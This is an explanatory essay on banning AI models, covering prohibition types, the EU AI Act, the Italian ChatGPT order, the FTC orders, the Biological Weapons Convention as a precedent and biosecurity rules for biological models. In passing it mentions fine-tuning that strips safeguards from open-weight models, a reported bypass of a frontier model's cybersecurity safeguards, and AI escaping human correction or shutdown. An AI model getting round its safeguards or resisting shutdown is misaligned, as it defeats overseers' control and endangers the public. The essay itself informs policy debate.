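# Banning specific AI models: which kinds of AI system could be prohibited, and who agrees

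## What it means to ban an AI model

A ban on an AI model is a rule against building, keeping, publishing, selling or using a certain kind of artificial intelligence program. Lawmakers have already written some of these rules. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), adopted in 2024, prohibits several practices, which *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists. They include social scoring and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, software that infers people's emotions at work or in school. Proposals elsewhere go much further, up to a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

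The idea that some bans on AI models are uncontroversial, like the ban on biological weapons, could mean two things. The weaker claim, that at least one kind of AI model should be illegal, is a judgement about what the law ought to be, and a single good example would establish it. The stronger claim is that people broadly agree on which kinds should be illegal. This is a factual claim about opinion, so it needs evidence of who agrees to what.

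Suppose one legislator wants to ban only programs that undress people in photographs, another only weapons that choose their own targets, and a third only superintelligence. All three accept the weak form, that some AI systems should be banned, yet each proposed ban loses by two votes to one. The same thing can happen within a single category. All three might vote to ban "dangerous biology models" but disagree about whether the phrase covers a program that designs vaccines.

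In September 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called it "the obvious thing" for Congress to outlaw catastrophic uses of AI, such as making a biological or nuclear weapon, in a post quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive US news site. Few people would object, but read literally, his ban would forbid only certain uses of AI and leave every model on the market legal. Even a ban on uses is harder to apply than it looks. Casar was responding to a report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, which had closed the accounts of several scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. Anthropic had found no concrete instance of bad intent and acknowledged that the work might have been ordinary research into vaccines or cures.

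### Models, weights and systems

An AI model is a trained program. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the program performs well, so anyone who has the weights has the model. An AI system is a model together with the product around it, such as an app, a chatbot or a weapon. ChatGPT is a system, and its maker, OpenAI, can replace the model inside it without changing the product's name. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls it somewhat artificial.

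The distinction matters because a model's abilities carry over into everything developers build on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such imagery, which can then appear wherever the model is used. That is a reason to apply a ban to the model. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, gives a reason not to. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so a regulator who inspects one model at a time may be inspecting the wrong thing.

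A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies usually keep the weights of such models on their own computers and give customers access over the internet, so the companies can also withdraw the models. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall them after release, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training).

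### Where in a model's life a ban applies

A ban can apply to training a model, keeping a copy of its weights, releasing it, selling access to it, or using it, and this choice determines who has to obey. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Casar sponsors with Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would apply from training onward. Laboratories would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, and the worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). A draft Senate bill would apply at release. It would let the federal government block individual models that it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The AI Act's rule on emotion recognition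 applies to both the seller of the software and the employer or school that uses it.

A ban on possessing a model is harder to enforce when the model's weights are open. A closed model is held by one company, so a regulator knows whom to contact. Copies of an open-weight model may be on thousands of private computers, and enforcing a ban on keeping them would require something like the powers police use against illegal images. The effectiveness of a ban on an open-weight model therefore depends largely on whether the law applies before release.

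In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argues for waiting. He expects governments to ban open-weight models in a panic after the first serious incident, which he thinks will probably be small, and he sees little sense in spending political effort on a ban before then. He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that no small attack may come before a very large one. A ban after the incident would also do nothing about the copies that people have already downloaded.

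### Use, capability and outcome

Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by what they target. A use prohibition forbids a particular application, whatever the system can do. A capability prohibition forbids any system that can do a certain thing, however it is used. An outcome prohibition forbids causing a specified harm, whatever the design or intent.

Suppose a country wants to stop AI-assisted poisoning. A use ban might prohibit anyone from using an AI system to plan or carry out a poisoning. A capability ban might prohibit companies from releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a lethal poison and giving it undetected. An outcome ban might prohibit companies from supplying an AI system that causes a death by poisoning. These rules lead to different results in ordinary situations, even though they sound like the same policy.

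| Situation | Use ban | Capability ban | Outcome ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man asks a chatbot how to poison his neighbour, and police stop him in time | The man breaks the law | Depends on how much the model could have helped | No breach |
| A company releases a model for hospital poison centres that knows which toxins kill and which ones routine tests miss | No breach | Probable breach, unless the law exempts it | No breach |
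| A foraging app labels a deadly mushroom as edible, and a family dies | No breach | No breach | The company breaks the law |
| A company releases a model able to guide a poisoner, and nobody misuses it | No breach | The company breaks the law | No breach |

The use ban does not affect the toxicologist, but it adds little to existing murder law. The capability ban is the only one of the three that applies before anyone has formed a plan, but it also affects the hospital, because treating a poisoning takes much of the same knowledge as committing one. Drafters could exempt hospitals, but somebody would then have to check who the customers are. Or they could ban only models that give large uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could already achieve without the model, which would require somebody to measure uplift and choose a cut-off. Legislators have mostly avoided that step. Schwab and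 colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found no prohibition that defines the capability threshold at which it takes effect. The outcome ban needs no such threshold, and it gives the maker of the mushroom app a strong reason to test its product. However, it applies only after someone has died, which is a serious weakness when the harm might be an epidemic.

Each type of ban also needs a different way of detecting breaches. According to Schwab and colleagues, capability bans imply testing before release, use bans imply policing conduct, and outcome bans imply incident reports and liability. Most of the existing legal prohibitions in their data are on uses (90), with 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes.

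Some writers think the law should regulate only how AI is used. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against regulating AI development, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, and that rules that try to make the models themselves safe could concentrate power in a few hands, perhaps irreversibly. This is a serious argument about general-purpose models, but a much weaker one against banning a program built for one harmful purpose. A capability ban also requires only a test for one specified ability, not a guarantee of harmlessness. The Carnegie Endowment essay argues that use rules often burden industry more than rules on models do, because the cost of compliance deters customers from adopting AI.

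Bans also differ in whether they allow exceptions and how long they last. An absolute ban has no exceptions. A conditional ban no longer applies if stated conditions are met, such as safeguards or official approval, and a moratorium lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. Campaigners use the term "red line" for an AI use or behaviour they judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. One bill can combine these forms, as the proposal from Sanders and Casar does with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced" AI until a federal regulator is in place. A legislator could easily support one of these measures and reject the other.

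### Categories and named products

The AI Act bans AI systems by category. As Fry notes, it classes technologies by what they do rather than listing them by name, so it can cover a product that nobody has invented yet. An order against a named product binds one company, often under a law unrelated to kinds of AI, and a competitor may go on selling something almost identical.

Italy's order against ChatGPT is the best-known example. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the service, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The authority's grounds all came from EU data protection law: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about individuals and did not check users' ages (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian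 Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). On 12 April the authority set out its terms, which included a privacy notice, an age gate and a way for people to object to the use of their data (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT was available again on 28 April (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023). The authority never held that chatbots of this kind should not exist, although newspapers called its order a ban. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

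The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered a company to destroy models. Everalbum, a photo app developer, had allegedly misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. The FTC settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. DisputeSoft, a software consultancy, dates the final order to 6 May 2021. The FTC objected to how Everalbum had obtained and kept its data, and face recognition itself remained legal.

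A later case came closer to a ban on a type of tool. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a company with an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce fake ones. The agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In the FTC announcement, its consumer protection director objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", an objection that anyone proposing a capability ban has to answer.

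In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two named frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces the order to a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in cybersecurity work, and describes it as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose. The government lifted the restriction within three weeks, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that access would start to return on 1 July.

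Much of the criticism concerned the procedure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026), a former acting commerce secretary, asked Congress to replace "haphazard lurches" with legislation. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, companies could not be certain what form the next intervention would take. A statute could meet these objections without settling which models are too dangerous to release.

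Some proposals use a criterion outside the three types, such as where a model comes from. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that US officials floated restrictions on Chinese models in 2026, including a ban on their use in government systems. Under such rules, an American model with the same abilities would stay legal.

### Four questions for every proposed ban

A phrase such as "ban dangerous AI" can refer to several different bans. Four questions distinguish them, and the same questions apply to bans on biological weapons and on superintelligence.

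- What exactly does the rule forbid? The answer should name the type of prohibition, the stage at which it applies, and any exceptions.
- Which legitimate activity would it catch? Much of AI is dual-use, or useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, so the answer is seldom "none".
- How would anyone find a breach? A test before release, a police investigation and an incident report need different institutions, and some bans have none of them.
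- Who agrees, who objects, and to which wording?

The last question has separate answers for the public, politicians and states. Common Dreams reported a September 2026 poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which 68% of likely US voters supported the proposal from Sanders and Casar. Two months later, after the Democrats had won control of Congress, Wilkins was still unsure whether the party's more moderate members would back the bill. Legislators have to accept more than the short description that poll respondents approve, including the bill's definitions, its penalties and the anger of anyone it affects by accident.

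States can disagree even where campaigners see an easy case. Sarah Myers West, director of the US research group AI Now Institute, argued before the AI Act took effect that society should be able to refuse biometric surveillance in public spaces. The EU prohibited the police from identifying people there in real time, with exceptions for missing persons, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The United States has no equivalent federal ban. Governments that name the same danger may still write different rules. Schwab and colleagues compared provisions on loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer correct or shut down, and no two of these four share a threshold: ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates prohibit AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans, New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a working off switch, Indian guidelines call for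 human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers to a process for deciding when not to proceed.

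## The ban on biological weapons as a precedent

Nearly every government has accepted a ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It has 189 member states, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The 1972 treaty also forbids states to develop, make or keep them, so a state can break it long before any attack.

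### A ban by purpose and quantity

Under Article I, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes (text in NTI, 1972). The article doesn't name specific germs, such as anthrax or smallpox. A list would have gone out of date as soon as somebody discovered or engineered a new pathogen.

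Analysts call this approach the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report from a treaty meeting, explains that a state may hold relevant material only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule resembles a ban on use, except that a state breaks it by preparing a weapon, even if it never uses one.

A vaccine company may lawfully keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to infect vaccinated animals and record how many survive. It would be unlawful for an army laboratory to keep the same number of vials of the same strain as starting stock for filling shells, although nobody could tell the two cultures apart under a microscope. If the army wanted the vials only to test gas masks, they would be lawful, because that is a protective purpose. Quantity matters partly as evidence of purpose. An inspector who found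 tonnes of dried spores at the vaccine company would have good reason to doubt that it was only making vaccines.

Article I has a separate test for hardware, forbidding weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". States have disagreed about what this covers. When one state reserved the right to decide for itself, the United States objected, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the US view, the ban covered items whose design showed that they could be used only for the forbidden purpose, or that their makers had intended them to be capable of that use. According to the overview, few items would meet these criteria.

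The remaining articles add specific duties to this promise. States had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. They may not help anyone else acquire such weapons, and each must prohibit them within its own territory, which extends the ban to companies and individuals. Article X protects legitimate science by giving members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The treaty has no end date, but a state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

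### Why states agreed

The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969 in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, and confined future American work to defence, immunisation and the control of disease. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then.

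Nixon's decision followed a six-month review by the National Security Council, which found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a less flattering account. Secret American field trials had shown that such weapons could kill on a mass scale, and US planners may have feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear bombs. On this reading, Nixon wanted other governments to believe, wrongly, that the weapons were not worth the effort. The review adds that he was under heavy criticism at the time for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

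Both accounts imply that the United States gave up little by accepting the ban. It had nuclear weapons, so it did not need biological weapons for deterrence, and it benefited if other countries went without them. Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, and most of the other states that signed had no programme to give up. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in December 1974.

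### How the treaty failed to bind

The Soviet Union signed the ban too, and then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

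The treaty provides for no inspections, so it gave other members no way to check compliance. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The first formal complaint came only in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

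Checking compliance is difficult even for a determined government, because so much of the equipment is ordinary. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, whose tanks can also grow pathogens. As an extreme example of a mistake, he cites the 1998 US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link the plant to weapons production.

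In the 1990s members began to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose defence research and companies' trade secrets.

The 2022 review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block the result. *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that the group could not complete a final report at its December 2025 session. In February 2026 delegates disagreed about what to verify. The United States wanted to focus on the promises not to hold weapons and to destroy stocks. Others wanted to include the article on peaceful exchange, which would mean also checking whether countries were sharing technology.

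They also argued about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations held that no verification system works without legal force, and in August the United States again raised questions about the wording, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over export controls, between states that want easier access to biological materials and states that want to keep the right to refuse a sale. This dispute is about legitimate activity and remains unsettled after half a century of practice.

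By the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because the draft's only step on verification would be for the 2027 review conference to set up another working group. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, leaving delegates five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told them that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance.

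In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the treaty's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* contrasted the offer with more than two decades of American opposition to verification. US delegates' positions in Geneva in 2026 give little sign that this opposition has changed.

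A ban may do some good even if nobody can verify compliance. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because states might have avoided weapons of doubtful military value even without a treaty.

### The argument from biological weapons to AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the UN Security Council to begin with limited agreements on AI, such as a ban on using it to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Most of that ban already exists for states. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes any made with the help of AI. A new agreement could add duties for AI companies or some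 way of checking compliance.

The more ambitious argument applies the precedent to AI systems themselves. It has four premises about biological weapons and one about AI:

1. The weapons can cause extreme harm that nobody can reverse.
2. A finished weapon has few legitimate uses, or none.
3. A law can define what it forbids.
4. A state that abstains gives up little advantage.
5. Some AI systems are similar in all four respects.

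The conclusion is that banning those AI systems should be as uncontroversial as banning biological weapons. How well this conclusion holds depends on the AI system.

**Extreme and irreversible harm.** An epidemic can keep spreading after the attacker stops, and an AI model that helped someone start one would contribute to that harm. Lewis doubts that such a model would change much, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not remove the risk of infecting one's own side. He counts only two cases of use, omitting Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five Americans. The risk of infecting one's own side also deters terrorists less than it deters generals.

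Superintelligence satisfies this premise only if contested predictions are right. Amodei told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", while Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, asks whether such prophecies are overblown. A program that makes fake nude images from people's photographs can do lasting damage to its victims, but the harm is much smaller than that of an epidemic. Smaller harm need not rule out a ban, since the EU prohibits emotion recognition at work even though it doesn't threaten lives. The risk of extreme harm matters mainly as a reason to ban something before it has hurt anyone.

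The premise that biological weapons have few legitimate uses applies to the finished weapon. Anthrax cultures, fermenters and expertise in microbiology all have peaceful uses, but a shell full of spores has none. A program built to produce sexual images of children also has no legitimate use, whereas a frontier model can draft a contract or help to design a vaccine. Biological AI models can be dual-use too. Lewis mentions US researchers who used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. The treaty allows this for the same reason that it allows the vaccine company's anthrax.

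**A definable target.** The treaty can work without a list of germs because it relies on purpose, and a large weapons programme leaves physical evidence of its purpose, such as drying plants and tonnes of culture. AI has no good equivalent of the quantity test. A hospital and a poisoner may run identical copies of a model. A regulator can measure how much computing went into training a model, but this indicates only its rough general ability, not hostile intent. Purpose is easier to establish when the maker has built it into the product. An undressing app's training data, interface and advertising all show what it is for. A law against such apps could borrow the American test for equipment and ask whether the design shows any other use, a test that almost all general-purpose models would pass.

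The United States lost little advantage by giving up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons. No government has a comparable substitute for advanced AI. Lewis thinks an agreement on AI first needs a shared perception of the threat, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis produced for nuclear weapons. He believes that China sees the risk but expects to manage it without pausing development, and that it might enter talks to slow the United States down. Companies also have a stake, because AI developers can sell each model they make along the way, whereas a biological weapons programme earns nothing before the weapon is finished. Undressing apps differ because no country's security depends on having them.

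| AI system | Extreme, irreversible harm | Few legitimate uses | Definable target | Little advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model built to design pathogens for an attack | Yes, if it works | Yes | Yes, by purpose | Yes, for most states |
| General-purpose frontier model that could help with such a design | Possibly | No | Only by testing its abilities | No |
| Program built to make sexual images of children | Severe, but on a smaller scale | Yes | Yes, by purpose | Yes |
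| Weapon that chooses its own targets | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No, for major military powers |
| Superintelligence | Yes, if the warnings are right | No, if people could control it | Disputed | No |

Only the model built for an attack satisfies all four premises, and a state that used one to develop a biological weapon would already be breaking the 1972 treaty. The sexual image generator satisfies three. Frontier models and superintelligence, the systems that worry campaigners most, fit the premises least, mainly because people expect them to do so much good.

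### The objection from civilian value

The strongest objection to the comparison is that those expected benefits give general-purpose AI vast civilian value, while biological weapons have none. Amodei himself, in an open letter that Honigsbaum quotes, wrote that AI could "cure most major diseases" and greatly speed up economic growth. The states that signed the 1972 treaty gave up a weapon that many of them did not have and few wanted, so on this view the treaty shows only that states will ban things they do not need. A country that gave up frontier AI, by contrast, would lose medicines, income and perhaps military strength.

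The usual reply is that general-purpose AI should be compared with biology, which also has enormous civilian value, rather than with biological weapons. The treaty prohibited only one purpose, making weapons, and protected the rest of biology in Article X. Lawmakers could treat AI the same way, banning its use to make weapons while leaving chatbots and vaccine design legal.

The reply is correct, but it supports a much narrower ban than some people who cite the treaty want. A rule copied from Article I would leave every frontier model on the market, just as the treaty left fermenters and anthrax cultures in laboratories. The treaty is a precedent for prohibiting hostile purposes, and anyone who wants to prohibit a capability would have to argue for that separately.

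One such argument is that moving from peaceful to hostile use is easier with AI. Turning a culture from a vaccine company into a weapon takes equipment, skilled staff and time, and somebody may notice. Turning an open-weight model to hostile use may take only some fine-tuning on a private computer. If so, a rule that applies only once there is evidence of hostile purpose could come too late. The argument is weaker for closed models, because the company running them can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It also depends on the model's advice being a large part of what an attacker needs, when the laboratory work may be the harder part.

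A purpose test also does not address accidents. Amodei told the Security Council that the two main dangers were misuse and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. The second can arise without anyone having a hostile purpose. The 1972 treaty has the same gap in biology. Scientists who make a virus more transmissible to study pandemics do not breach it if their purpose is peaceful, even if the virus escapes. A ban on superintelligence would have to apply to developers with good intentions, so nuclear agreements that set numerical limits on material may be a closer model.

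## AI models that could help make biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans things according to their purpose, so it would easily cover an AI model that a government built to design a weapon. But most of the models that worry biosecurity researchers have an innocent purpose, and people disagree about whether to ban those. Legislators could aim a ban at a model made for weapons work, a specialised biological model trained on genetic data, or a general chatbot with extensive knowledge of biology.

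A law against AI models trained to design germs for an attack would let prosecutors charge a model's owner before he had harmed anyone, for example if police found the model while searching his flat. The law would not hinder science, since no vaccine laboratory trains a model for that purpose, and legislators seem unlikely to oppose it. But it would achieve little on its own, because someone planning mass murder is unlikely to fear one more criminal charge, and police would need some other reason to search his flat.

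A specialised biological model works much like a chatbot, but its developers train it on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. It learns which sequences tend to occur in living things, as a chatbot learns which words tend to follow one another. It can then estimate the effect of a mutation or propose a sequence that does not exist in nature. Drug designers want these abilities. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, according to Bettelheim and Owens's *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026).

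Chatbots and biological design tools pose different threats. The US think tank CSIS argues in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that chatbots could lower the knowledge barrier for novices, while future design tools could help people make more harmful or entirely new agents. A ban meant to stop amateurs would have to cover chatbots. Design tools matter more to people who can already do the laboratory work. The boundary between the two is becoming less clear because developers now connect chatbots to biological models, databases and laboratory equipment. A rule about any one of these components could miss what they do together.

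### Specialised models and the data they learn from

Unlike chatbots, biological models cannot refuse to help with a weapon, because they have no representation of what their users intend. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that most of the protection has to come from outside controls. Rules written for chatbots also fit these models poorly. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that developers often publish biological tools openly, and that the tools need less computing power to train. A threshold based on computing power could therefore miss them.

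Some developers have voluntarily left data about viruses out of training to reduce the risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus tasks when their makers excluded such data. But when some of the same researchers gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about those viruses improved. Excluding the data gives little protection once anyone can download both the model and the missing data.

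Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to control the data that these models learn from. Computing power and code are widely available, but new measurements of how a virus behaves require money and expertise, so a rule about data would bind fewer people. They propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

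| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Only users with an accredited identity |
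| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and severity, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

In the secure environments, approved researchers would submit code to run on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records, through the OpenSAFELY platform. If somebody trained a model on highly hazardous data inside such an environment, the operators would not let the raw weights leave, so the rule about data would also restrict the release of a few models.

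The proposal would not affect most biology research. It covers only newly created data, and regulators would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write definitions clear enough to apply without guesswork, and these would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the controls to make it safer to publish biological models openly, because people who wanted to modify a model to cause harm would lack the data to do it.

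The proposal covers only new data, which makes it easier to accept but also weaker, because data already on the internet stays there. The tiers are also based on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models have predicted viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the tiers if this proved generally possible. The outbreak exception would have to work within days, because the most hazardous data in a new epidemic may be what vaccine designers need first.

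Support for the five levels is less broad than some reports suggest. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) stated that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the abstract of Bloomfield, Black and colleagues' *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), in the journal Science, they had endorsed an earlier and more general public appeal. It followed a 2025 conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules for genetic engineering. The appeal asked for measures to stop people using AI for purposes such as making biological weapons, and for a system to control access to data. Four of the paper's authors had joined it. Conference organisers accepted any appeal that at least 10% of attendees endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant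 DNA guidelines*. The endorsements show that many specialists want some control over data, but not how many would accept the five levels.

The US National Academies were more sceptical in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), arguing that restricting large swaths of training data would probably hinder research and was impractical, because a model's abilities depend on the data. This is compatible in principle with restricting a narrow band of data, but the two positions could conflict over level 1, which covers the sequences of every virus that infects an animal or a plant.

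Another approach is to restrict the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan to make access to biological AI tools depend on each tool's risk, which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, in January 2026. This could work for a tool that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights are already public. Both plans resemble licensing more than prohibition. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins researcher who helped write the data proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access".

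### Official rules on biological risk

The main official measures of 2025 and 2026 also do not ban these models. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies can largely choose how they do this. Their methods differ too much to compare easily, and regulators see little of how companies respond to a worrying result. The duty might not apply to a model that handles only DNA, because such a model might not count as general-purpose.

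US reviews of new models for such risks still relied on voluntary consultations in September 2026, according to Bettelheim and Owens, who report growing calls for the government to set safety standards. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needed to know that somebody was reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. A White House testing framework from August is also voluntary. It selects models by their skill in cybersecurity and hacking, with no mention of biology, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report on the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

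Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a stricter system, in which government-licensed private auditors would enforce biosecurity safeguards in frontier models. It also warns that overreaching regulation could slow American progress in medicine and AI. Supporters of such a system want companies to make their chatbots safe before selling them. They are not asking for a ban on all chatbots that can answer biology questions, which would cover nearly every capable chatbot.

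### How much chatbots help novices

The case for treating chatbots more strictly depends on how much they add to a person's ability to make biological weapons. The *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published by the biotechnology magazine GEN, calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", and two controlled studies from February 2026 show why.

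*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and worked alone, without instruction. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly assigned group could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

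Only four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. Growing cells worked for 68.8% of chatbot users and 55.3% of the other group, and almost every intermediate stage of the work was reached by more people with chatbots than without. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

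The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the estimated range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Companies have since released much more capable models. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from good advice because they can carry it out.

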